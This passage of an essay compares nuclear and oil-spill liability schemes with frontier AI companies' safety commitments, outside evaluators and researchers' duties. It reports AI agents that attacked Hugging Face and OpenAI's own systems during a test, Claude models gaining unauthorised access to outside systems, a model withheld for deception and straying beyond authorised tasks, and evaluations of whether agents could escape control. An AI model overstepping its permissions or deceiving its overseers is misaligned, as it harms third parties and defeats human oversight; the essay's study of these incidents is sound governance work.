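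Who takes part in the negotiations also matters. When European governments prepared a similar nuclear treaty, adopted in 1960, Doeker and Gehring found that three groups shaped the draft: governments that wanted nuclear power, suppliers that wanted no liability, and insurers that wanted to limit theirs. Nobody represented the people who might be harmed. In the oil talks, coastal states with beaches to protect argued against states with large fleets, and shipowners ended up with more liability than before.

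Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 as a ten-year measure and has extended it every time it was due to expire. In 2005 it renewed the law through 2025 and told the NRC to report by the end of 2021 on whether the country still needed it, taking account of private insurance and new knowledge about safety. The industry then backed a bill to extend the law by another 20 years, and in 2024 Congress extended it by 40, to 2065.

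An AI company might ask for a similar cap, arguing that it can't insure against a catastrophe. If legislators agreed, the cap would be hard to remove later, because investors would have put money into the company expecting the cap to stay.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The pool gives each reactor owner a stake in how the others run their plants. At today's rates, a utility with ten reactors could owe about $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

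In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it. Devanney, a blogger critical of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thinks the accident made owners realise that the Price-Anderson Act had tied them together in a "suicide pact". That is probably only part of the explanation, because the pool payments were much smaller in 1979 and the utilities also had reason to fear that another accident would turn the public against every plant in the country.

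The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of experienced operators, some on loan from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. They watch the staff at work so they can notice bad habits that paperwork wouldn't show. INPO then grades the plant and shows the industry's chief executives, but not the public, how the plants compare. An executive whose plant does badly has to face colleagues who know it and who could end up paying for his mistakes.

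Poor INPO grades also carry a financial penalty, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* describes it as dominating property insurance for American plants. Because the utilities it insures also own it, careful utilities pay for careless ones' accidents and have good reason to insist on inspections. Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

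The NRC also backs INPO with its legal power to close plants. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its managers to change. After the shutdown, INPO took its complaints to the utility's board, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

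The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes an extraordinary transformation in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and the "surprising success of self-regulation". The improvement is hard to credit to INPO alone, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there were no plants outside it for comparison. Rees's account is good evidence that peer inspection can work with a regulator behind it, but not that it would work without one.

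A shared pool could give AI companies a similar reason to check on each other. Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would each owe $1 billion if any of them caused a disaster, and Dogwood has a 2% chance of causing one this year. Dogwood's carelessness then costs each of the other three an expected $20 million this year, so together they should be willing to spend up to $60 million on inspections that would remove the risk.

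Nuclear utilities could open their plants to one another more easily than AI companies could, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories. An engineer from one AI company who inspected another would see a direct competitor's secrets. AI companies would probably need outside inspectors, such as embedded evaluators, and lose some of the practical knowledge that INPO gets from staff on loan from utilities.

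### Handover and permanence

This table sets the three cases beside the research pauses led by scientists.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Coverage | Verification | Money | Sanction | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOVALOP and CRISTAL, 1969–97 | Oil spills and the threat of national laws | Half of world tonnage at first, later nearly all private tankers | Certificates; experts checked claims | Shipowners' insurers, then cargo owners | Lost contracts and port access | Fixed terms; ended in 1997 |
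| Price-Anderson, since 1957 | Utilities could not get enough insurance | US commercial reactors | Federal licensing; insurers' site assessments | Insurance, then a pool of owners | Legal penalties | Ten years at first; now 2065 |
| INPO, since 1979 | Three Mile Island | All US nuclear power stations | Peer inspection | Utilities' fees | Peer pressure, premiums, the NRC | None |
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Fear of a Nazi bomb | A few laboratories, then American journals | Review of papers from 1940 | None | Delayed publication | None; the government took over |
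| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Fear of new germs | Scientists worldwide, by request | Publication would expose a breach | Research grants | Reputation, later loss of grants | The Asilomar conference |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Alarm at two studies | About 40 signatories | No formal checks | Research grants | Reputation and funders' disapproval | 60 days, extended to a year |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | A warning from 38 scientists | Scientists worldwide, by request | No formal checks | Scientists asked funders not to pay | Reputation and loss of funding | When evidence shows it is safe |

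The tanker schemes and the recombinant DNA moratorium had the clearest handovers. In both, the founders knew from early on which public body or treaty should take over, and the successor could use their rules or experts from the start. Participants also stood to gain from the change, because biologists could resume their work and tanker owners could stop paying for a scheme they hardly needed.

Price-Anderson had an expiry date but no successor, and the industry gained from every renewal. A deadline therefore seems to help only if the people who decide on renewal, or those who lobby them, would benefit from letting the scheme end. OPOL, by contrast, became permanent because the treaty offered victims too little to be worth ratifying. INPO has lasted because it works alongside a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instead of filling in for one. The two prepared the commission's *Tenth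 National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) together. A temporary scheme that becomes permanent is a problem mainly when it prevents a better one from replacing it.

These patterns are only suggestions for designing AI schemes, because seven cases are too few to separate the effect of a named successor from that of an expiry date or a frightening accident. The cases are also famous, and voluntary schemes that collapsed early probably left fewer records. Even close copies of a successful design can fail. A convention covering hazardous chemicals at sea closely followed the tanker treaties and had the same two layers of compensation. Governments revised it in 2010 to make it easier to join, but by 2015 it had still not come into force.

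## What frontier AI companies owe

Frontier AI companies rely mostly on safety policies that each company writes for itself and can change when it likes. The companies have no shared insurance pool, and no body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects them all.

Frontier AI companies have duties because they create the risk, profit from it and are often the only ones who can reduce it quickly. It is less clear which of these duties they may make conditional on their rivals' behaviour. The table lists six duties, starting with the hardest to dispute.

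| Duty | What it involves | Does it bind a company acting alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Know the risk | Testing models during training as well as before release, and searching for past incidents | Yes |
| Disclose it | Publishing incidents and risk assessments, apart from details that would help attackers | Yes |
| Secure the models | Stopping thieves from taking models, and models from escaping tests | Yes, though people disagree about how much security |
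| Submit to outside checks | Giving independent assessors access and letting them publish | Yes |
| Hold back what cannot be shown safe | Delaying training or release until there is a good argument for safety | Yes, if the model itself would be dangerous; disputed if rivals' models already pose the same danger |
| Slow down | Limiting how fast capabilities grow | Only in part |

A slowdown that every company joined might reduce the risk more than the other five duties combined. But even a company acting alone has a duty to find out what its own models can do.

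### How the promises became conditional

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a policy in which a company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards such a model would need. GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic promised to pause if its models were about to reach a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready.

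That promise always had an exception, which was narrow at first. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception, for cases where another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the American government to act.

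Other companies wrote similar clauses. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others followed. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

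OpenAI's conditions are better than none, but they would work less well if several companies used them at once. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all have safeguards rated 80 on some scale, and Dogwood releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 20. Alder could drop to 30 and still be more protective than Dogwood. It could also truthfully say that its change added little to the danger Dogwood had already created. Birch and Cedar could say the same, and the least careful company would then set the standard for everyone.

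In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and divided its policy into commitments it will keep whatever other companies do and recommendations for the whole industry. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps this division and requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

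Anthropic has also made two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards.

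There is a large gap between these two cases. Suppose Alder had made the same promises, led by two months, and knew that Birch and Cedar were careful but Dogwood was not. Alder would owe no delay under either promise, because two months is hardly a clear lead and one careless rival is enough to cancel the other promise. The real industry looks a lot like this. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart".

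The burden of proof has also shifted. Under its older policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them. GovAI points out that it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Companies know little about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it often won't be able to tell whether these conditions are met. In such cases, the current policy leaves the weaker safeguards in place, while the older one would have kept the strong ones.

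GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to think it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. That seems right but incomplete. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve the decision. It has promised to say so when it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk rivals have already created.

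In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. But it defined that risk by whether the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so Meta's model would arguably not count if a rival's already enabled the same attack. In its August 2025 framework, xAI, now part of SpaceX, aimed for a model that answered fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions about weapons and lied in less than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. These targets have the advantage that anyone can check them, but the second would allow a model to lie in 49% of cases.

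Chinese developers have mostly made promises as a group. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a national industry alliance in December 2024, on matters such as testing and transparency. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that models should not cross. A foreign rival would find it hard to tell from either document when a particular Chinese company would stop. Anthropic would need that kind of evidence before its conditional promises took effect.

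### Knowing and disclosing

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses hard tasks that gave agents no safe way out, and how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests.

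The economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is speculative, but the incident shows that a company's duties must begin before release, because a company could have followed a strict rule against releasing unsafe models and still have caused the attack.

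Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do the embedded evaluation itself, but OpenAI came to a similar view. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. For now, OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

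Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents. After searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, it announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems three times. It had missed a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes the much larger search that followed. A first pass over 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

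Only Anthropic could have run that search, which is a good argument for leaving much of the work of finding problems to companies. But Anthropic found the fourth incident only while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, so the prospect of outside review did some good before the review began.

According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed another late discovery in its August risk report, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

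Both companies deserve credit for these disclosures, which they would have owed even if a rival had stayed silent. Admitting an incident may hurt a company's reputation, but it doesn't help a rival build a better model. The harder cases involve technical evidence about the risk that would also help competitors. A company can reasonably keep that evidence from the public, but it then has a stronger duty to show it to someone independent.

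### Securing the models

If Alder's model is dangerous in the wrong hands, Alder has to protect it even if Dogwood leaves its own model unprotected. Most people would accept this duty for ordinary security, but they disagree about whether it extends to protection against hostile governments, which is expensive and slow to build.

Anthropic has promised to keep its current security whatever others do. But it now treats RAND Security Level 4, which would protect a model against theft by state-level attackers, as a recommendation to the industry. In May 2025 it had already narrowed its main security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers at that level would come mostly from many users getting past the safeguards rather than from theft.

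The risk of theft can partly justify a company in making its security conditional on its rivals' security. If a foreign intelligence service could steal an equally good model from Dogwood next week, Alder's extra billion dollars of security would achieve little. This excuse weakens as Alder's lead grows. A thief who wants the best model has to steal it from the company that made it, so the leader owes the strongest security, however easily a thief could take a worse model elsewhere. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed its next model partly to have more time to secure its weights, as a leading company should.

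### Letting outsiders in

Outside checks grew quickly in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could escape control. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, as Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people.

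OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first assessors, and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic's example probably helped, although both companies had promised outside auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord.

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much an outsider can learn from a company's own documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was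 low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

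The evaluators had better access for their next assessment, but they could publish less of what they found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered.

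That reason for secrecy is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research could make the race faster. Secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. An outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered, and METR can't fully explain the redactions without revealing the secret. A better arrangement would let evaluators give the unredacted evidence to a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which could judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic could offer this without a change in the law, subject to any secrecy rules that bind it.

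Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR itself disclosed those ties and the fact that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. An accountant with similar connections would probably have to step aside.

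Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when they become inconvenient. Still, the public learned several unwelcome things about Anthropic from the October review, so METR's closeness to the industry has not made it useless. Companies could address part of the objection themselves by promising a fixed term of access, publishing the reason if they end it early, and using several evaluators with different backers. Even then, six people would be very few to review a company that had to search 481 million transcripts for its own mistakes.

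### Holding back a model

OpenAI gave the clearest recent example of restraint in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that month, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

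The episode shows that a company in close competition can withhold a flagship model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and that this need not ruin the company. OpenAI's customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as failure. If it had quietly lowered the standard instead, few outsiders would have known.

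A threshold can also lead to more safeguards without stopping a model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September that an earlier Astra model was the first to meet its "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy called for stronger safeguards at that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing and that OpenAI was revising its framework. Using that much computing for monitoring is a serious commitment. It is less reassuring that OpenAI was rewriting its rules just as a model reached their highest level, even if the July attack gave it good reason to.

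How often a company must hold back a model depends on who bears the burden of proof. If critics must show that a model is dangerous, companies will release nearly everything, because critics have less access and less time. If the company must show that its model is safe, it may soon be unable to release anything much stronger, given the AI Security Institute's doubts about current safety methods. Anthropic's recommendation of a "strong argument" falls between the two. Under it, companies can make a simple argument while models cannot do great harm, but must provide much more once they can.

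That rule seems sensible, and companies should follow it for their own models without waiting for others. A developer whose model would help people make biological weapons adds to the danger even if a similar model already exists, because attackers then have another supplier and another set of safeguards to try to defeat.

### Slowing down

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the companies are, and said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait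 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time these steps would gain. In a model from Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Each day of delay at Anthropic therefore postpones those capabilities by about an hour and a half. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

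The 14-day wait looks much better. If developers kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, Lifland expects it to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are very uncertain. They measure only lost time, so a six-week delay that prevented the theft of a model would be worth far more than 2 to 3 days.

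Still, the comparison suggests that a company wanting to slow AI development should restrict how it uses new models in research, not just delay its training runs. A waiting period before such use also puts a company at less of a disadvantage if rivals adopt it too, and embedded evaluators could check compliance fairly easily from records of which models researchers used.

OpenAI treats pacing as a joint task for companies and governments, and in the autumn it promised concrete proposals. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, proposed shared safety standards but called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI has a fair case for waiting for others before it makes a long and costly delay, but not for refusing a short waiting period or failing to say what agreement it would accept.

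### Whether a company can judge its own risk

Supporters of self-governance can argue that companies hold the transcripts, understand the models and can act faster than legislatures. METR's team had started work inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, while the European Commission had to wait a year after its rules took effect before it could enforce them.

Amodei calls the argument from example the "race to the top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and recruits, customers and the press then push its rivals to match it. The idea has some support, since other companies copied Anthropic's framework, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. But companies can also copy weaker promises, and GovAI worries that others will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to loosen their own policies without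 adding anything in return.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages rivals to compete on speed as well as safety. If Anthropic's safety practices are still badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the result is faster development and a safety standard that is too low. Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for staying in the lead, since a company could give up some of its lead and keep much of its influence.

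Self-judgement is a problem even when companies are honest. A company that must adopt costly safeguards once it crosses a capability threshold has an incentive to doubt that it has crossed it. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as a reason for abandoning its older rules, under which declaring a high capability level could have forced a pause.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much room for judgement there is. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Because progress compounds, developers who normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year would achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) at double the rate. In July Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not meet the second test, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help.

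That reading is defensible, because a steady trend is less alarming than an accelerating one. But Anthropic's conditional promises to delay and its duty to get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report both depend on this threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone other than Anthropic should decide such questions. Until a public body can, companies could agree to treat a threshold as crossed whenever their evaluators think it plausible, which would be a small burden if the evaluators rarely thought so.

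### The view that companies should stop now

Some critics think all these duties miss the point, because nobody should be building more powerful models. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that a year or two won't be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. Lifland favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China raced ahead anyway, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to it.

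Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Besides his worry about authoritarian states, he cites AI's great benefits and his belief that it can be built safely. He adds in the second of his two essays that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Lifland's plan needs governments, because a company can't negotiate with China. "Stop now" is a weaker demand when made of one company today, because its exit might do little for safety if its rivals carried on, and METR thinks the risk from the models it reviewed was low. A company could also stop training stronger models but keep selling the ones it has, which would give up much less than closing.

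The argument is much stronger for the next generation of models. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because the July models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and every frontier company is trying to make its models more capable. As they succeed, that reason for reassurance weakens. If safeguards and alignment methods don't improve quickly enough to compensate, a company that takes its own test seriously will have to stop, whatever its competitors do.

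Amodei's promise to stop would therefore mean more if Anthropic said in advance what would trigger it. The company could name the abilities at which it would no longer rely on its models being too weak to be dangerous, and the evidence of safety it would need by then. It could let its embedded evaluators say publicly when the models had those abilities, and agree not to train a stronger model until the evidence existed. OpenAI and the other companies could do the same, and none would need a rival's permission to write down its conditions.

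## What individual researchers owe

A company acts only through the people who work for it. At a frontier AI company, hundreds or thousands of people write the training code, run the tests and prepare a release. Almost any of them could truthfully say that the model would have come out much the same without her. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the same problem in government and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

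Thompson thinks it is a mistake to put all the responsibility on the person at the top or on the organisation as a whole. Thompson holds someone responsible if her acts helped cause the outcome and she didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. It doesn't matter that a colleague would have done the same, because if that excused one employee it would excuse them all.

Even so, Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, concedes that an oil spill or a financial crisis often does more damage than individuals can reasonably be blamed for. Thompson proposes putting particular people in charge of finding and fixing faults in how the organisation works. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, naming someone who must approve every test environment would have been more useful than ranking the blame of everyone who had worked on the one involved. Such a person needs to be independent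 and well informed, but Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because people learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

Most employees will never hold a post like that, and still have to decide what to do about their own small part.

### Whether a small part counts

Suppose an engineer at Alder finds a way to train models with 1% less computing power. If Alder's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, she has brought its next model forward by about a day and a half.

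In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases make no difference, but every 25th one triggers another order. A customer who doesn't know where she is in the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so on average her purchase causes one more to suffer.

Alder's managers might similarly approve a giant training run once engineers have found 25 savings of 1%. If the run would kill 1,000 people on average, like Alder's model in the earlier example, each saving would account for 40 of those deaths and one twenty-fifth of the run's benefits. So if the engineer doesn't know how close the managers are to approving the run, her saving is worth making only if the run is worth doing, however small her part is.

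Budolfson (2018) disputes this kind of calculation in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. One purchase may be much less likely to change production than the average suggests, depending on how the supply chain works. The same could be true at Alder. If the delivery of chips determines when the run starts, a 1% saving will almost never make the run start earlier.

Other contributions have no trigger but do a tiny amount of harm to a great many people. Parfit (1988) argues in *What We Together Do* that these small harms can add up to a serious one. If the engineer's work raised everyone's chance of dying by one in a billion, nobody would notice the change, but among eight billion people it would kill eight on average. Parfit had earlier thought that some cases required considering what a group does together, but withdrew that claim in the 1988 draft because considering the effects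 of single acts was enough. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible harms but finds Parfit's arguments for this highly questionable, including the claim that pain can get worse without anyone feeling the difference. That dispute matters less for AI because deaths are perceptible harms.

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, argues that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as a vote can help a candidate who wins easily. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, says an act can help only if it's possible that the outcome won't happen, partly because too few people act, and also possible that it will, partly because enough do. For example, passengers bailing out a sinking ship don't help if pumps that can't fail are about to start.

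This account fits someone who writes one of the hundreds of safety tests that a model must pass. Her test helps as long as the results could still change what the company does. If managers have already decided to release the model regardless of what the testers find, her test makes no difference, and the harm it was meant to prevent will still happen.

Nefsky thinks the resulting duty is imperfect, meaning that people must act on it often enough over time but not on every occasion. An engineer therefore needn't refuse every task that speeds up a risky project, though she should worry if she has never refused one. Asker objects that Nefsky's account fails the standards Nefsky sets for rival accounts, including that minor inconvenience shouldn't easily outweigh the reason to act. Some tasks, such as switching off a safeguard, are serious enough to judge one at a time.

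Christopher Kutz holds that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference their own actions make. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010), he applies this to everyone who took part in the bombing of Dresden. In another of Kutz's cases, an engineer designs control modules for a company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz considers the engineer complicit even if he has doubts about the company's aims.

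A comparable role at an AI company might be a technician who keeps the computers running and never touches a model. She could say that she only looks after servers. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer points out that some people can believe such things without psychological strain, and thinks Kutz relies too much on their psychology. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether the description makes sense given what the organisation does. The technician's description doesn't, because the servers are there to train frontier models.

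Kutz's principle also applies to safety researchers, who take part in the company's work even if they make it less dangerous. They owe a justification for taking part, though they may have a very good one.

Ludwig (2019) argues in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* that when people beat someone to death together, each is as much to blame as if he had done it alone, however many take part. Ludwig thinks the same holds if people merely foresee that their separate acts will combine to cause a death. By contrast, if twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car, each is responsible only for the $1,000 he took. An AI catastrophe would be more like the killing, so on Ludwig's view an engineer who foresaw it and still contributed would be fully to blame, even if a thousand others contributed too. But Ludwig sets aside roles and hierarchies in organisations, and holding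 everyone at a company fully responsible doesn't help much in deciding who should do what.

### What an employee can do

| Option | What it can achieve | When it achieves little |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a task | Delays the work and makes a manager deal with the reason | A colleague can take over the same day |
| Raise a concern inside | Can fix a fault quickly, without revealing secrets | Managers already know and have accepted the risk |
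| Warn outside | Reaches regulators, the press and voters | The warning is too vague for anyone to check |
| Organise with colleagues | Gives people who are replaceable one by one some real power | They ask for something the company was happy to give |
| Resign | Withdraws a skill, and attracts attention if the person explains why | The person is easy to replace and leaves quietly |
| Stay to do safety work | Improves tests and safeguards | The results can't change any decision |

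Raising a concern internally is usually the best first step because it requires the least sacrifice and the people who can fix the problem are nearby. An employee should do this in writing so that managers can't later say they didn't know.

Organising is probably the most powerful option, and AI company employees have used it successfully, though not for safety. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days.

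Resigning is hard to undo and ends a researcher's access to information, so it is a poor choice for someone who could still stop a bad decision. It becomes a better choice once managers have stopped answering the researcher's objections.

### Who owes more

A chief scientist can postpone a training run, much as Paul Berg postponed an experiment before Asilomar. She also sees unpublished test results, so she can hardly claim ignorance. A junior engineer may not know that a safeguard failed last month, but by Thompson's standard, the engineer has no excuse if she deliberately avoided finding out.

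Researchers sometimes have more bargaining power than people who outrank them. If only five people in the company can fix a certain training fault, each of them can insist on a safety condition that a vice-president of marketing could not. These researchers owe more because managers have to listen to them.

Researchers may owe less when acting would require a large personal sacrifice. Suppose two engineers at Alder do the same job. One has already made $10 million from company shares, and the other supports her parents and needs the job to keep her visa. It would be harsh to demand that the second resign. The first would have much less reason to object, since she can afford to leave and has already profited from the work. However, some duties require so little that they bind both engineers, such as asking an awkward question or telling a manager that a test was badly designed. Neither may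 help deceive a safety inspector, no matter what she would lose by refusing.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. They said that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and that whistleblower laws focused on illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

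They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that ban criticism about risk, and no financial punishment for it;
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

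One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly", according to Verma and Tiku in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*. Quartz reported that he had given up his equity to criticise the company openly.

OpenAI had already said in May 2024, before the letter came out, that it would not take back former employees' vested shares over such agreements. In October 2024, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. The biggest change since the letter was in California law.

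### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident of a type listed in the law, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

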